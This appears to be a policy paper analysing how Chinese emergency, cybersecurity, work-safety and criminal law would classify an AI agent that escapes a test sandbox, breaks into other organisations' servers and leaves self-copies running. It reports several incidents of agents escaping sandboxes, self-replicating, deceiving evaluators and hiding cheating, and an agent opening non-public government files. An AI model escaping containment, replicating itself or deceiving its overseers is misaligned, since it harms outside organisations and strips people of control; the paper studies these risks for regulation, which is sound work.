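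The main objection is that such policies are voluntary in China. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments in December 2024 and promised to assess their models before release, but practice has lagged behind. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks, and none had done so by the end of 2025. Western companies break such promises too. Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had failed to publish frameworks, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

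Zhang and colleagues see this as a reason for mandatory rules. Providers of public generative AI services that can influence public opinion must already register their models, and a 2025 national standard sets out the documents they need and 31 risks to test for. The regulator could also require a safety policy with several thresholds beyond the model's present abilities, and add tests for catastrophic risk to the assessment. A February 2024 draft of the same standard mentioned self-replication, malware and biological or chemical weapons as long-term risks. Zhang and colleagues concede that companies auditing themselves may under-report, that rigid government rules have their own drawbacks, and that thresholds work only for dangers somebody has thought to measure.

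China has recently taken some steps towards binding rules. The research centre's bulletin for July 2026 reports that the standards authority approved work that month on a compulsory national standard for the security of AI agents, and that the National Development and Reform Commission said it would speed up the drafting of an AI law. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that the authorities have begun building a common safety test for models, aimed at concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations. Judging by its title, the agent standard covers agents in use, which is closer to the runaway case than to a model still under test.

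Even a compulsory version of the proposal would leave a gap if it worked only through registration, because companies register a model when they want to offer it to the public. The developer in the capability case could use its model only internally, for instance to test its own networks, and never register it. To cover that model, the obligation would have to begin during training. The closest existing equivalents are the general duties in Articles 35 and 60.

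## Would a runaway agent count as a cyber incident?

In the runaway case, an agent breaks into the servers of two other organisations, copies files and leaves its own programs behind. Under Chinese rules this is very probably a cybersecurity incident, which would place it in the accidents and disasters category. The National Plan has listed cybersecurity, network data security and information security incidents in that category since February 2025.

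The cyber incident label would not cover every loss of control, because it requires damage to networks or data, and an AI system can escape its operators' direction without causing any.

### Cyber incidents as a kind of accident

The listing is fairly new. The previous general plan, which the State Council published in 2006, did not name cyber incidents in any of the four categories. Local governments treated them as emergencies anyway. Cangxi County in Sichuan cited both the Emergency Response Law and the old general plan as grounds for its 2023 trial cyber plan. Shanghai's plan for network and information security incidents also cites the law and the city's own general plan. Neither plan assigns cyber incidents to one of the four categories in the passages that define and sort them. An official in Cangxi could therefore have handled a hacked hospital as an emergency without deciding whether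 it was an accident or a social security incident.

The 2025 list puts cyber incidents as a group under accidents, which stretches the ordinary meaning of the word because many are deliberate. Zhong Lun's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, a Chinese law firm's guide, quotes an engineer at the national computer emergency team on persistent attacks by sophisticated hacking groups on key Chinese institutions. The National Plan puts a successful attack of this kind in the same category as a factory fire.

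A cyber incident can be deliberate or accidental, so officials can classify a runaway agent's break-in to a server without deciding whether the agent "meant" to do it or was just trying to finish its task. The police may still investigate the same event as a crime, and an operator that suspects a crime must report it to them.

### What the definitions require

The basic definition comes from the National Cybersecurity Incident Emergency Response Plan of June 2017, which appears to be still in force. The Party's cyberspace office drew up the plan, which sets out six types of incident and four levels of warning and response, according to Xinhua's *China introduces emergency cybersecurity plan* (2017). Universities and counties copy its wording into their own plans. The version used by China University of Mining and Technology defines a cyber incident as an event in which human factors, software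 or hardware faults, natural disasters or similar causes harm networks, information systems or the data in them and have a negative effect on society.

The CAC's reporting measures, which took effect on 1 November 2025, define the term more broadly in Article 12, but both definitions have the same three elements.

| Element | 2017 national cyber plan | 2025 reporting measures | Runaway case |
|---|---|---|---|
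| Cause | Human factors, software or hardware defects or failures, natural disasters and the like | Adds network attacks, vulnerabilities or hidden dangers, and "other factors"; force majeure replaces natural disasters | A gap in the sandbox, then an attack by the agent |
| Target | Networks and information systems, or the data in them | Adds business applications | Servers, files and an online service at two outside organisations |
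| Damage | Harm to the target and a negative effect on society | Harm to the target and an adverse effect on the state, society or the economy | Intrusion, copied files, implanted programs and a service offline |

GB/T 20986-2023, a recommended national standard for classifying and grading cyber incidents, provides the more detailed categories. The grading guidelines attached to the reporting measures follow this standard and list examples, according to Article 12 of the measures in China Law Library's English translation, *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*. A 2025 Beijing draft on how government departments should write their cyber plans also cites the standard and revises its incident classes.

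The newer classes fit AI agents somewhat better than the 2017 types. Those types, as Cangxi copied them, are harmful programs, network attacks, destruction of information, harmful content, equipment failures, disasters and a category for everything else. Northwest A&F University's March 2026 plan, which drew on the classification guide, also lists "operating violations" and "abnormal behaviour". Either phrase could describe an agent that uses its legitimate access in a way nobody approved.

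### The runaway case against each element

Cause is the easiest element to satisfy. Neither definition mentions intention or requires a human attacker. The company's decision to run the exercise and its misconfigured sandbox are human factors, the agent's break-in is a network attack, and the 2025 version covers any remaining cause under "other factors". The event would get the same label whichever of these was treated as the real cause.

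The target is just as clear, because the agent entered other people's servers and one organisation lost a service.

Damage is harder to establish, because the event must affect the state, society or the economy as well as harm a computer system. The international law firm CMS, in *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents*, reads this as damage to national security, social order, economic development or public interests, and treats personal problems such as online fraud as outside the reporting duty. If the two organisations were small firms and no customer noticed anything, an official could call the harm private. That is difficult to argue once a service that people use has gone offline and an unknown number of programs are still running, so this element is probably met in the runaway case.

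The general definition of an emergency, in Article 2 of the Emergency Response Law, covers events that "may cause" serious social harm, but both definitions of a cyber incident require that harm has already occurred. The capability case therefore cannot be a cyber incident, since the model has damaged nothing. The reporting measures mention hidden dangers, but as possible causes of an incident. That supports treating the test result as a hidden danger under the Emergency Response Law.

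In the runaway case, the copied files and interrupted service make the event a cyber incident, but they may fall short of serious social harm. The event is an emergency because of the harm the remaining programs could still do.

The person who first classified the incident would probably not know that an agent was involved. Under Article 7 of the reporting measures, an operator must give the type of incident in its initial report but may send its analysis of the cause up to 24 hours later. An administrator who finds strange programs on a server would choose "network attack" or "malicious program" based on what is visible. Shanghai's plan divides these types further, into subtypes such as vulnerability exploitation, backdoor attacks, Trojans and information theft, and an administrator can apply each of them without knowing who or what was responsible.

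### A low grade for an event nobody can stop

Cyber incidents have four grades, and only the top three trigger a duty to report under the CAC's measures. For an ordinary company, Zhong Lun gives these as the main thresholds for the third grade, "relatively significant":

- disruption of essential services such as water, transport or medical care that affects more than 30% of the people in at least one prefecture, or more than 100,000 people;
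- leakage or theft of important data that poses a relatively serious threat to national security and social stability;
- leakage of the personal information of more than 1 million citizens;
- direct economic losses above 5 million yuan.

The threshold for the top grade, "particularly major", is far higher. Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, gives as examples a critical infrastructure system whose overall operation stops for six hours or more, and the loss of personal information on more than 100 million people.

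The runaway case could easily fall below all of these figures. If the two organisations are a software firm and a university laboratory, the damage so far might be some copied files, a day without one service and the cost of cleaning the servers. That would be a "general" incident, the lowest grade. If one of them runs hospital bookings for a large city, the same actions could count as "relatively significant" or worse.

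None of the thresholds measures whether anyone can stop the event, which matters most in a loss of control. If the losses so far are equal, a conventional break-in to two servers that was over by the time the owners noticed gets the same grade as an intrusion by an agent whose copies are still spreading.

Other provisions partly make up for this. The National Plan's early-reporting duty on local authorities still applies to a low-grade incident that may grow. Operators' reports must also describe how the incident is likely to develop and what further harm it could do. But a general incident does not require a report, so the operator would not have to provide this forecast. A company that looked only at its losses to date could conclude that it had nothing to report to the CAC, and the information that would most worry the authorities would stay in its logs.

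### TC260's emergency guide for generative AI

China also has an emergency guide written specifically for AI. TC260 adopted its Guide on Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Security Emergency Response on 15 September 2025, after a consultation in December 2024 that lasted two weeks, according to Digital Policy Alert. The guide applies to companies that provide generative AI services and to the departments that respond to incidents. It covers preparation, monitoring and early warning, response, and review.

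The guide has ten types of incident, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025), a regulatory news service's summary. Concordia AI, in its newsletter AI Safety in China, concentrates on three of them:

- content security incidents, where a service produces harmful or illegal material, including advice on hacking or stealing data;
- data security incidents, such as leaks, tampering and the poisoning of data;
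- cyberattacks, such as tampering with a model or flooding a service with traffic until it fails.

In the cyberattack examples, the AI service is the victim, whereas in the runaway case the AI system is the attacker and its victims may not offer any AI service. An official could still reasonably put a runaway agent under cyberattacks, because the name fits and, as Lexis China reports, TC260 considered causes, attack methods and harms when it sorted incidents. The copied files would also allow "data security". However, the measures that follow suit a service under attack better than one that is attacking. Concordia AI mentions suspending the service and retraining the model as containment steps, but in the runaway case the company has already shut down its machines, and the agent's remaining programs use copies of the model that other firms host.

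The guide may not apply at all, because the company was running an internal exercise and may not have been providing a service to anyone.

There are four severity levels, based on the importance of the affected services or data, the business loss and the social harm. Concordia AI gives large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security as an example of level 1, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data as an example of level 2. The agent's two intrusions could reach level 2 if the copied files held enough personal records. As with the general cyber grades, the factors do not include how hard the system is to stop.

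Concordia AI says the guide mainly covers known and near-term risks. It mentions AI-driven cyberattacks only briefly, and doesn't mention other dangerous misuse or loss of control. Concordia AI still considers the guide useful because it sets up response teams, drills and reporting channels that could later serve for more advanced risks. That seems fair for the reporting channels, but a response team that has rehearsed only for attacks on its own chatbot would be much less prepared to trace a program through other companies' servers.

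### Self-directed attacks in the 2026 Framework

A year later, TC260 described almost exactly the missing event in its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0. It warned that an agent working towards a legitimate goal may break the rules, form an intention to attack, and attack information systems by itself. It said that in serious cases this could cause large-scale cybersecurity incidents without warning.

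The Framework's term here, 网络安全事件, is the one the CAC uses in its reporting measures. This passage is the closest any official Chinese text comes to classifying a runaway agent, and it treats the result as a cyber incident. It is weak authority, though, because the Framework is guidance and TC260 wrote the passage to describe a risk to networks, not to assign the event to an emergency category.

An accompanying box attributes such attacks to ordinary weaknesses. Agents now have permission to access networks, run programs and handle files, so when the limits on the model, the isolation of the test environment or the monitoring is inadequate, a fault in the model's reasoning can lead directly to real actions. This fits the "human factors" in the definition well, since people set the permissions and built the isolation.

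The coloured public warnings in the National Plan are for events that officials can foresee. If an attack starts "without warning" inside a company's test and reaches other networks within hours, the authorities would normally skip the warning stage and begin with the response.

### The incidents of 2026

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, said in September 2026 that risks once known only from scenario exercises now had real cases to investigate. Two of those cases partly match the runaway example. Neither took place in China, and the reporting measures apply only to networks and services there, so the Chinese definitions can be applied to them only hypothetically.

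The July intrusion at Hugging Face by escaped OpenAI agents is the stronger match. The United Nations' independent scientific panel on AI reviewed it in its first thematic brief, published on 21 September. 青州广电's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), from a local broadcaster in Shandong province, reports the panel's findings that the agents deceived the evaluators and tried to hide their cheating, and that no human ordered any of their steps. Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University, told the broadcaster that Hugging Face did not know at first who was attacking it and had considerable trouble before it defended itself successfully. The Straits Times reports that Hugging Face later examined the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, because the more restricted American models were less useful for the forensic work.

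If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, the intrusion would have been a cyber incident. An attack caused it, the target was a company's information systems, and the harm included at least the unauthorised access and the work of repelling it. The wider effect is also plausible, because many developers download models and data from Hugging Face and an intruder there could affect them all. The grade would depend on how much data the agents took and what the intrusion cost, and could well be low.

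A report written to these definitions would leave out much of what alarmed the panel, whose brief had the risk of losing human control in its title. Deceiving evaluators and hiding cheating do not harm a network, so they would appear only in the analysis of causes, if at all. The report would be much the same if a human hacker had left the same traces.

Classification can depend heavily on the data involved, as an earlier case shows. Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, announced on 23 September that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access in June to a government health insurance statistics portal and opened files that were not public. OpenAI notified Australia only on 10 September, by writing to a public email address. The Chinese broadcaster's account mentions no damage to the portal. The best-fitting definition is in the industry ministry's trial plan for data security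 incidents, which covers data "illegally obtained" or illegally used as well as data leaked or destroyed. The plan also covers harm to the lawful rights of a single person or organisation. It applies only to industry and information technology, so an incident at an equivalent Chinese health portal would have to fall under a similar rule from another department.

Kimi K3's escape from a British test sandbox in August, by contrast, would not have been a cyber incident if it had happened in a Chinese laboratory. It would have been a hidden danger, like the result in the capability case. The cause is present, but The Straits Times mentions no harm to any outside system. The only target was an environment that the testers had built for this purpose, and a successful test of a sandbox hardly damages it.

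In both the K3 case and the Hugging Face case, a model got past the limits its testers had set. The classification depends on whether the model could then reach a real organisation's server, which depends on the testers' network as much as on the model.

### Where the label stops fitting

An agent can cause a cyber incident without breaking into a system. The coding assistant that wiped a company's production database already had access to it, but the event still fits the definitions because software destroyed the company's data. An event involving valid credentials is harder to classify when the systems and records keep working properly and the damage occurs elsewhere.

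Suppose an office agent with permission to make payments sends a company's money to the wrong accounts, or places a long series of ruinous trades. The payment system has processed each instruction correctly and its records are accurate. The 2025 definition includes harm to business applications, but it is difficult to say what harm the application has suffered. Calling the event an "operating violation" would not settle the question, because that is a class within the standard, and classes only sort events that are already cyber incidents. TC260's Framework does cover the problem, listing excessive permissions among the risks of agents. The misuse may also be harder to notice than an intrusion, because the log shows an authorised user doing authorised things.

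The label has a different weakness when a model misbehaves only inside its developer's own systems. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory tested how 21 language models responded to either a sudden rise in workload or a cut in the resources they were running on. Concordia AI reports that more than half tended towards "uncontrolled self-replication". If a model really did copy itself across its developer's machines faster than staff could remove it, it would be out of control by the definition used here.

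Whether a runaway agent would count as a cyber incident would depend largely on the financial loss. Copies of the agent that crowd out a training run and cost the company more than 5 million yuan might qualify as a relatively significant incident on the loss alone, if an official accepts that one company's loss is an adverse effect on the economy. Copies that only occupy idle machines would cause no harm and would not count, although they could be the more serious warning sign. The authorities would then have only the general duties on hidden dangers, which depend on the company to report what it has found.

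Physical harm alone isn't a cyber incident, because the definitions require damage to a network, an information system or data. TC260's Framework describes how robots in factories, hospitals and traffic may injure people or break things because the underlying model misjudges a situation or the control software has a defect. Software defects are a listed cause of cyber incidents, but without such damage an injury doesn't count, even if the fault lies entirely in a model.

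The answer changes if an agent reaches the machine through a network. Shanghai's plan has a separate type for attacks that make industrial control systems fail. Liu Dian gave the example of an agent interfering with a city's traffic lights, which Liu considered possible in theory but not imminent. The interference would be a cyber incident, and the resulting crashes would be transport accidents. Both belong to the second category, so the category would be the same whichever officials put first, but different departments would handle each.

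## Would it count as an industrial or technical accident?

If an AI failure injures people or wrecks machinery without harming any network or data, the cyber label does not apply. The accidents category has older entries that might apply: work-safety accidents at companies, transport accidents, failures of public facilities and equipment, and nuclear accidents. A robot fleet that ignored its operators and crushed a warehouse worker would count as a work-safety accident with little dispute. The runaway agent fits poorly because officials grade these accidents by deaths, serious injuries and direct financial loss, and the agent has hurt nobody.

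### Machines that act on a model's decisions

Chinese regulators call AI that controls a physical machine "embodied AI" (具身智能). TC260's Framework 3.0 lists causes of accidents with such machines, including model misjudgements, software defects, false signals fed to a sensor, sudden changes of light that confuse a sensor, and hardware failures.

TC260's *工业具身智能安全标准化研究* (2026), a research report on embodied AI in factories, has more concrete examples. An ordinary industrial robot repeats a preset program, usually behind a fence, while embodied AI senses its surroundings and decides what to do, often next to people. In one scenario, a collaborative robot suddenly speeds up for reasons nobody can explain and pins a car-assembly worker against a fixture. Emergency stops and electronic fences may react milliseconds too late. In another scenario, heavy dust leaves all the laser-guided mobile robots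 unable to navigate at once, and goods stop moving through the whole plant. TC260 presents these as risks and cites no accidents of either kind.

If an AI loss-of-control event happened at a company, the State Council's *Regulations on the Reporting, Investigation and Handling of Work Safety Accidents* (2007) would probably apply. They cover accidents in production and business activities that result in casualties or direct economic loss, whether the cause is a worn brake or an AI model's error.

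The accident label does not depend on loss of control, though. If a robot breaks a worker's arm and a colleague halts it with the emergency stop, that is a work-safety accident, even though people could still stop the machine. If a fleet of robots does not respond to any stop command for an hour but touches nobody, it is out of control, yet there may be no accident to record.

Some machines come under other laws. In the 2014 text reproduced by the CECC, a United States congressional commission, the *Work Safety Law of the People's Republic of China*, the statute behind the regulations, defers to separate rules on road, rail, water and air transport, nuclear safety and "special equipment" such as lifts and cranes. A crash between a self-driving lorry and a bus would therefore be a road accident, and an AI-controlled crane dropping its load would involve the special-equipment rules. Both would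 still belong to the accidents category.

Electricity also has its own system, the most useful one for AI. The State Council's revised power-accident regulation, in force from 1 January 2027, defines a power accident as one that affects the stable running of the power system or the normal supply of electricity. Officials grade it by the size of that effect, so if an AI system controlling a power station ignored its instructions and shut down the generators, the event could reach a high grade with no injuries. If people also died, the higher of the two possible grades would apply. Grid dispatchers can order generators on or off and cut customers' supply to prevent a collapse, so they have a way to contain the failure even if nobody can correct the model.

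### Grading by deaths, injuries and direct loss

Article 3 of the State Council's 2007 regulations sets four grades of accident for ordinary companies. An accident reaches a grade if it meets that grade's threshold on any one of the three measures.

| Grade | Deaths | Serious injuries | Direct economic loss (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particularly major (特别重大) | 30 or more | 100 or more | 100 million or more |
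| Major (重大) | 10 to 29 | 50 to 99 | 50 million to under 100 million |
| Relatively significant (较大) | 3 to 9 | 10 to 49 | 10 million to under 50 million |
| General (一般) | Fewer than 3 | Fewer than 10 | Under 10 million |

A 1986 national standard counted as direct economic losses the costs of injuries and their aftermath, including clean-up and compensation, and the value of destroyed property. It treated lost production as indirect. A replacement standard, listed in Code of China's *Statistical requirements for direct economic losses caused by work safety accidents* (2025), took effect on 1 July 2026. The example below uses the 1986 headings, which the new standard may have changed in detail.

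Suppose an official accepted that the runaway case was a work-safety accident. The amounts here are invented but plausible for two organisations of modest size.

| Consequence | Amount | Counts towards the grade? |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and serious injuries | None | Yes |
| Specialists hired to clean the servers | 600,000 yuan | Yes |
| Equipment ruined | 300,000 yuan | Yes |
| Compensation for the copied files | 900,000 yuan | Yes |
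| Income lost while one service was offline | 4 million yuan | No, indirect |
| The AI company's own work, stopped for checks | 6 million yuan | No, indirect |
| Programs still running on other firms' machines | Unknown | No |

The direct loss is 1.8 million yuan, below the 10 million yuan required for a "relatively significant" accident, so the event is a "general" accident, the lowest grade. Counting the indirect losses would raise the total to 11.8 million yuan and the grade to "relatively significant". If the AI company later compensated the offline organisation for its lost income, that payment would arguably become a direct loss. The direct loss would then be 5.8 million yuan, which is still in the lowest accident grade but above the CAC's 5 million yuan threshold for a "relatively significant" cyber incident.

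The regulations might not apply at all if staff reinstalled the servers during their normal working hours and nobody claimed compensation, because the direct loss would then be close to zero.

As under the cyber grades, the surviving programs do not raise the accident's grade. An accident involving physical machines can receive a higher grade even if no one is injured, because equipment is expensive. TC260's factory report warns that an attacker who disrupted the timing between cooperating machines could cause equipment losses in the tens of millions of yuan, enough for the third grade or above.

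### Accidents that nearly happened

Work-safety rules do take some account of danger that has not yet caused harm. The work-safety regulator's 2009 reporting rules cover serious near misses as well as accidents. An event qualifies if it:

- puts ten or more people in danger;
- leaves three or more trapped or missing;
- forces the emergency evacuation of 500 or more;
- seriously pollutes the environment;
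- threatens an important site such as a power station, chemical store, port or airport.

A catch-all covers other serious cases. The company must report to the county authority within an hour of its head learning of the event.

These rules would cover the robot fleet that ignores its stop commands, if at least ten workers were in its path, and an AI controller that brought a chemical store close to an explosion. The agent in the runaway case has put nobody in physical danger, so it would qualify only through the catch-all, or if one of the servers it entered was used to run an important site.

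Article 44 of the 2007 regulations also lets the State Council or a local government order an investigation under those regulations when an accident has caused no casualties but has had a very bad effect on society. A runaway agent that alarmed the whole country might meet that description. However, the decision is discretionary, and the article does not raise the event's grade.

Officials could also change the measures used for grading. Article 3 allows the central work-safety regulator, together with other departments, to issue supplementary rules on grading. These rules could in principle add the number of machines an AI system has reached, or how long it has resisted being stopped, without a new law. The power regulation is a precedent for grading accidents by their effect on a system, although the State Council set that measure itself.

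### What the label would add

The best reason to use the accident label is that work-safety law makes somebody responsible for the hazard before anything goes wrong. Under the State Council's 2019 regulation on work-safety emergencies, the head of a company is fully responsible for its emergency work. Lexis China reports that in January 2026 the MEM published a draft regulation on finding and removing hidden dangers, which also covers companies' primary responsibility. A warehouse operator could not easily excuse itself by saying its robots had made their own decisions.

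This matters because responsibility for embodied AI tends to be spread across several parties. TC260 warns that unclear responsibility could leave no basis for holding anyone accountable after an accident. The law firm Han Kun notes that the robot maker, the model company, the cloud provider, the installer and the customer may each control part of the system. It advises finding out who can set the machine's permissions, who can update or stop it remotely, and who holds the records needed to reconstruct what happened. Work-safety law takes the simple approach of starting with the company where the accident occurred, but that company may be the customer, with no way to stop the model.

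This classification also brings an established investigation procedure. A team drawn from government, safety regulators, police and trade unions, with outside experts if needed, must establish the cause and responsibility and propose preventive measures. It normally has 60 days, not counting time spent on technical tests, so it would have time to examine a model properly. The duty to preserve the scene would be harder to apply, because the scene of an AI accident includes logs and model versions on a cloud provider's machines, which a routine update could overwrite.

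But the grade determines who investigates. The State Council or a department it authorises investigates accidents of the top grade, and county governments investigate general accidents. If a general accident caused no casualties, the county can let the company investigate itself. If an official classified the runaway case as a work safety accident, the developer whose sandbox had failed could therefore end up running the inquiry.

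Expertise is another difficulty. Huang's *应急管理部:2026年将重点聚焦自然灾害防治等* (2026) reports the MEM's priorities for 2026, which leave out AI safety, as do the published accounts of the five-year plan. Local governments are still deciding who supervises new industries. In March, the Chongqing district of Tongliang promised in its *2026年全区安全生产和防灾减灾救灾工作要点* (2026) to keep clarifying those duties. In its factory report, TC260 found no policy dedicated to the safety of industrial embodied AI. The National People's Congress Standing Committee amended the Emergency Response Law and the Work Safety Law on 6 November 2026, but changed only provisions on planning.

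An investigation team can hire the expertise it lacks, as it would for an unfamiliar chemical. The thresholds are the more serious objection, because they depend on harm that has already happened. The work-safety label fits well for robots and factory controllers that injure people or destroy equipment, and the missing expertise is a practical problem. For a software agent like the one in the runaway case, the label gives a grade no higher than the cyber label does and sends the case to a ministry that knows less about computers.

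### Nuclear accidents as a precedent

Nuclear accidents belong to the same category as factory fires but are handled almost entirely differently. The 2007 regulations exclude accidents at nuclear facilities, and so does a draft national standard on accident investigation. Nuclear accidents have their own law, national emergency plan and national coordinating committee, and the National Nuclear Safety Administration, part of the environment ministry, regulates the plants. Article 17 of the Emergency Response Law allows this. It normally makes county governments responsible for managing emergencies, but makes an exception where a law or administrative regulation puts a central department in charge.

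The nuclear authorities also measure severity differently. In August 2026 Dong Baotong, the head of the nuclear regulator, reported that China had never had an event at level 2 or above on the international scale for nuclear events, according to Xinhua. The scale runs from 1 to 7 and takes into account the radiation released, the people harmed and how many layers of protection failed. A turbine fire at Spain's Vandellòs plant in 1989 released no radioactivity but was still rated level 3 because it disabled safety systems.

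China's rules for nuclear power plants take a similar approach. The lowest of their four emergency states, "emergency standby", begins when certain operating conditions or outside events could endanger the plant, so staff go on alert before any radiation escapes.

A scale of this kind would rank the two AI cases more sensibly than the work-safety grades do. In the runaway case, the sandbox failed, the company noticed only hours later, and shutting down its machines did not stop the copies, so the event would rank high despite its 1.8 million yuan of direct loss. In the capability case, every safeguard is still working, so the finding would rank at or near the bottom, as a hidden danger should.

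The comparison has limits. A country has a modest number of nuclear plants, all licensed and at known addresses, and engineers broadly agree on which safety systems each one needs. By contrast, any firm with enough computers can run an open-weight model, and the company in the runaway case cannot even count the copies of its agent. Developers also have no comparable agreement on which safeguards count or how to tell that one has failed. A specialist AI regulator would need to settle both questions before its scale could mean much.

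## Would it count as a public security matter?

Officials often have to ask whether anyone meant the harm when they classify an event under the social security category (社会安全事件), which they don't need to do for an accident or a cyber incident. Most of the category's entries in the National Plan, from criminal cases to religious incidents, involve people acting against other people or against the state. But the financial, foreign-related and "other" entries depend on what the event affects or where it comes from, so an event with no culprit can fall under them.

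The capability case fits none of these entries, because nobody has committed an offence and nobody outside the company knows enough to be alarmed. The runaway case fits if a person turns out to be behind it or if it disrupts markets or public order, and arguably if it crosses a border. Officials could also go outside the four categories and treat either case as a national security matter.

### A category for human conflict

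The Emergency Response Law's provisions on social security incidents are designed for situations where there are people to negotiate with. Article 34 extends the duty to mediate disputes down to residents' and villagers' committees, the lowest level of local organisation. Article 35 requires every employer to deal with internal problems that could lead to such an incident and to stop conflicts from escalating.

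Article 78 sets out what an organisation must do after an emergency. After an accident, it must rescue people, control the source of danger, seal off the area and stop the harm from spreading. After a social security incident that arose from its own problems or involves its own staff, it must report it and quickly send a senior person to the scene to calm people down.

In the runaway case, the company has to find and remove programs on other firms' machines. The accident instructions describe this job fairly well. The public security instructions, under which a manager goes to the scene to calm people down, don't fit because there would be only servers there.

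The preventive duties also differ. Articles 33 and 58 require governments to survey sources of danger and build monitoring networks, but the county surveys and the networks are for the first three categories. If officials treated a dangerous model as a possible social security incident, these duties would not clearly cover it. The monitoring list in the National Plan, which includes AI security, is not limited to those three categories.

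An AI system could still cause a mass, ethnic or religious incident, for instance by flooding a city with false reports of an attack on one community. The emergency would be the riot that followed, and classifying it would not settle the status of the AI system. The same would be true of an epidemic that began with a model's advice.

### When a person releases or steers the agent

If someone deliberately sends an agent into other people's servers, the event is a criminal case and the agent is the tool. The main offences are in Articles 285 and 286 of the Criminal Law, which cover breaking into computer systems, taking data from them, controlling them illegally and damaging them. Neither article requires the offender to type the commands or choose each target personally.

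The threshold for prosecution is low. A 2011 judicial interpretation treats illegal control of 20 computers, or an economic loss of 10,000 yuan, as serious enough for the general offence in Article 285. The loss includes what victims spend on restoring their data and systems. In the worked example of the runaway case, cleaning the servers cost 600,000 yuan. A person could therefore easily go to prison for a break-in that ranks as a "general" cyber incident.

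People are already directing agents to do this kind of work. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) describes an Anthropic report on a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude for what the company called an "autonomous vulnerability research program". Anthropic identified two of the group's operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. The group found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Because finding flaws is different from breaking in, the criminal case would depend on what the group then did with them.

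The Counter-Terrorism Law defines terrorism more narrowly, requiring violence, sabotage, intimidation or similar means, and a political, ideological or comparable aim. An agent that hacks a server to pass a test has no such aim, however much damage it does. A terrorist group that used an agent to disable a hospital would meet the definition. In March 2026 Tsinghua CISS published a collection of papers on how terrorist organisations and cross-border crime groups might misuse advanced AI. Misuse of this kind always involves a human offender.

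The criminal label therefore fits best where there is least loss of control, as when an agent attacks the targets its user gave it. Crime and loss of control overlap when a person starts something and then cannot stop it. For example, a student might release a self-copying agent as a prank and find that it ignores the command to shut down. The police could arrest the student, but that would not remove the copies.

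### When nobody intended the break-in

The runaway case is hard to classify because no human ordered or wanted the intrusion. Under the Criminal Law, only people and, for certain offences, organisations can be criminally liable. An AI agent is neither, so the police would have to look for an offence by the company or its staff.

| Criminal Law | Conduct | State of mind | In the runaway case |
|---|---|---|---|
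| Article 285 | Breaking into systems, taking data or controlling them; supplying tools for this | Intention | The agent did the first three, but no person intended them |
| Article 286 | Damaging a system or its data, or spreading destructive programs | Intention | A service went offline, but no person intended it |
| Article 286-1 | A network service provider refuses a regulator's order to meet its security duties, with serious results | Intention | Possible later, if a hosting firm refuses to remove the agent's programs |
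| Article 134 | Breaking safety rules in production or operations and causing a serious accident | Negligence | Closest to the company's actual failure |

Under Chinese criminal law, a person acts intentionally if they know that harm will result and let it happen. A company whose staff watched the agent leave the sandbox and kept it running to see what it would do could be guilty under Article 285. In the runaway case, the staff noticed some hours later and shut the machines down, which suggests carelessness rather than intention.

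The Criminal Law does not punish harm that people could not foresee. Since the intrusions of 2026, a developer has a much weaker argument that nobody could have foreseen an agent escaping from a test. But negligence is a crime only where the law specifically provides for it, and the computer offences do not cover negligence.

Article 134 does cover negligence, and prosecutors use it after accidents in mines and factories. Under a 2015 judicial interpretation, it applies when an accident causes at least one death, three serious injuries or a direct loss of 1 million yuan. The direct loss in the worked example was 1.8 million yuan, which would be enough. It is much less clear whether a security test of a model counts as "production or operations", or which safety rules the company broke. Even if a court accepted both points, the conviction would be for causing an accident, which is a reason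 to put the event in the accidents category.

The public security label would fit for the first day or two, while the police had reason to suspect a crime. The National Plan lists criminal *cases*, and the police can open a case before they know who is responsible. But if investigators traced the attack to an unattended test, they might find that nobody should face criminal liability, and the Criminal Procedure Law would then require them to drop the case. They could reach that conclusion while the agent's programs were still running, and the emergency would then need another label.

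Chinese writers have noticed the problem of responsibility without tying it to the emergency categories. Weng Chunlu (2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, a paper from the Central Party School, proposes making algorithms and data flows more transparent, partly because it is hard to hold anyone responsible after an AI accident. Weng compares the worst case to Chernobyl, which was an accident. According to a Chinese summary, a September 2026 article by State Security Minister Chen Yixin lists the difficulty of assigning responsibility for automated decisions among the ways AI disrupts the governance of society.

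### When the agent comes from abroad

"Foreign-related" (涉外) is a promising entry for AI events, because it needs no offender and many agents run on foreign models or servers. The National Plan does not define the term. A sensible reading would require the foreign connection to be a large part of what makes the event serious, for instance because the event threatens foreigners in China, Chinese interests abroad or relations with another government. If the term literally covered any event with a foreign party, the crash of a foreign airliner in China would be a social security incident, even though the plan lists transport accidents in the second category.

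An AI system abroad could accidentally break into a Chinese organisation's systems. The Chinese news site Ifeng reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluations of its models and found three cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems, using weak passwords among other methods. If one of these organisations had been a Chinese hospital, officials would have had little reason to call the event anything but a cyber incident while it looked like routine hacking. Once they traced it to an American company, it could have become a diplomatic matter.

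Such an intrusion could also fall under the harsher label of espionage. Article 4 of China's Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, treats a cyberattack on state bodies or critical infrastructure as espionage if a spy organisation or its agents carry it out, order it or fund it. Another clause covers any foreign organisation or person that steals documents or data bearing on national security, even if no spy organisation is involved.

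In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent opened files that were not public on a government portal. If the portal had been Chinese and the files sensitive, an investigator could have considered the second clause. But "stealing" implies that somebody wanted the data, so a company that did not know what its agent had opened would have a reasonable defence. Investigators would need the company's logs to check that defence, and the logs would probably be in another country.

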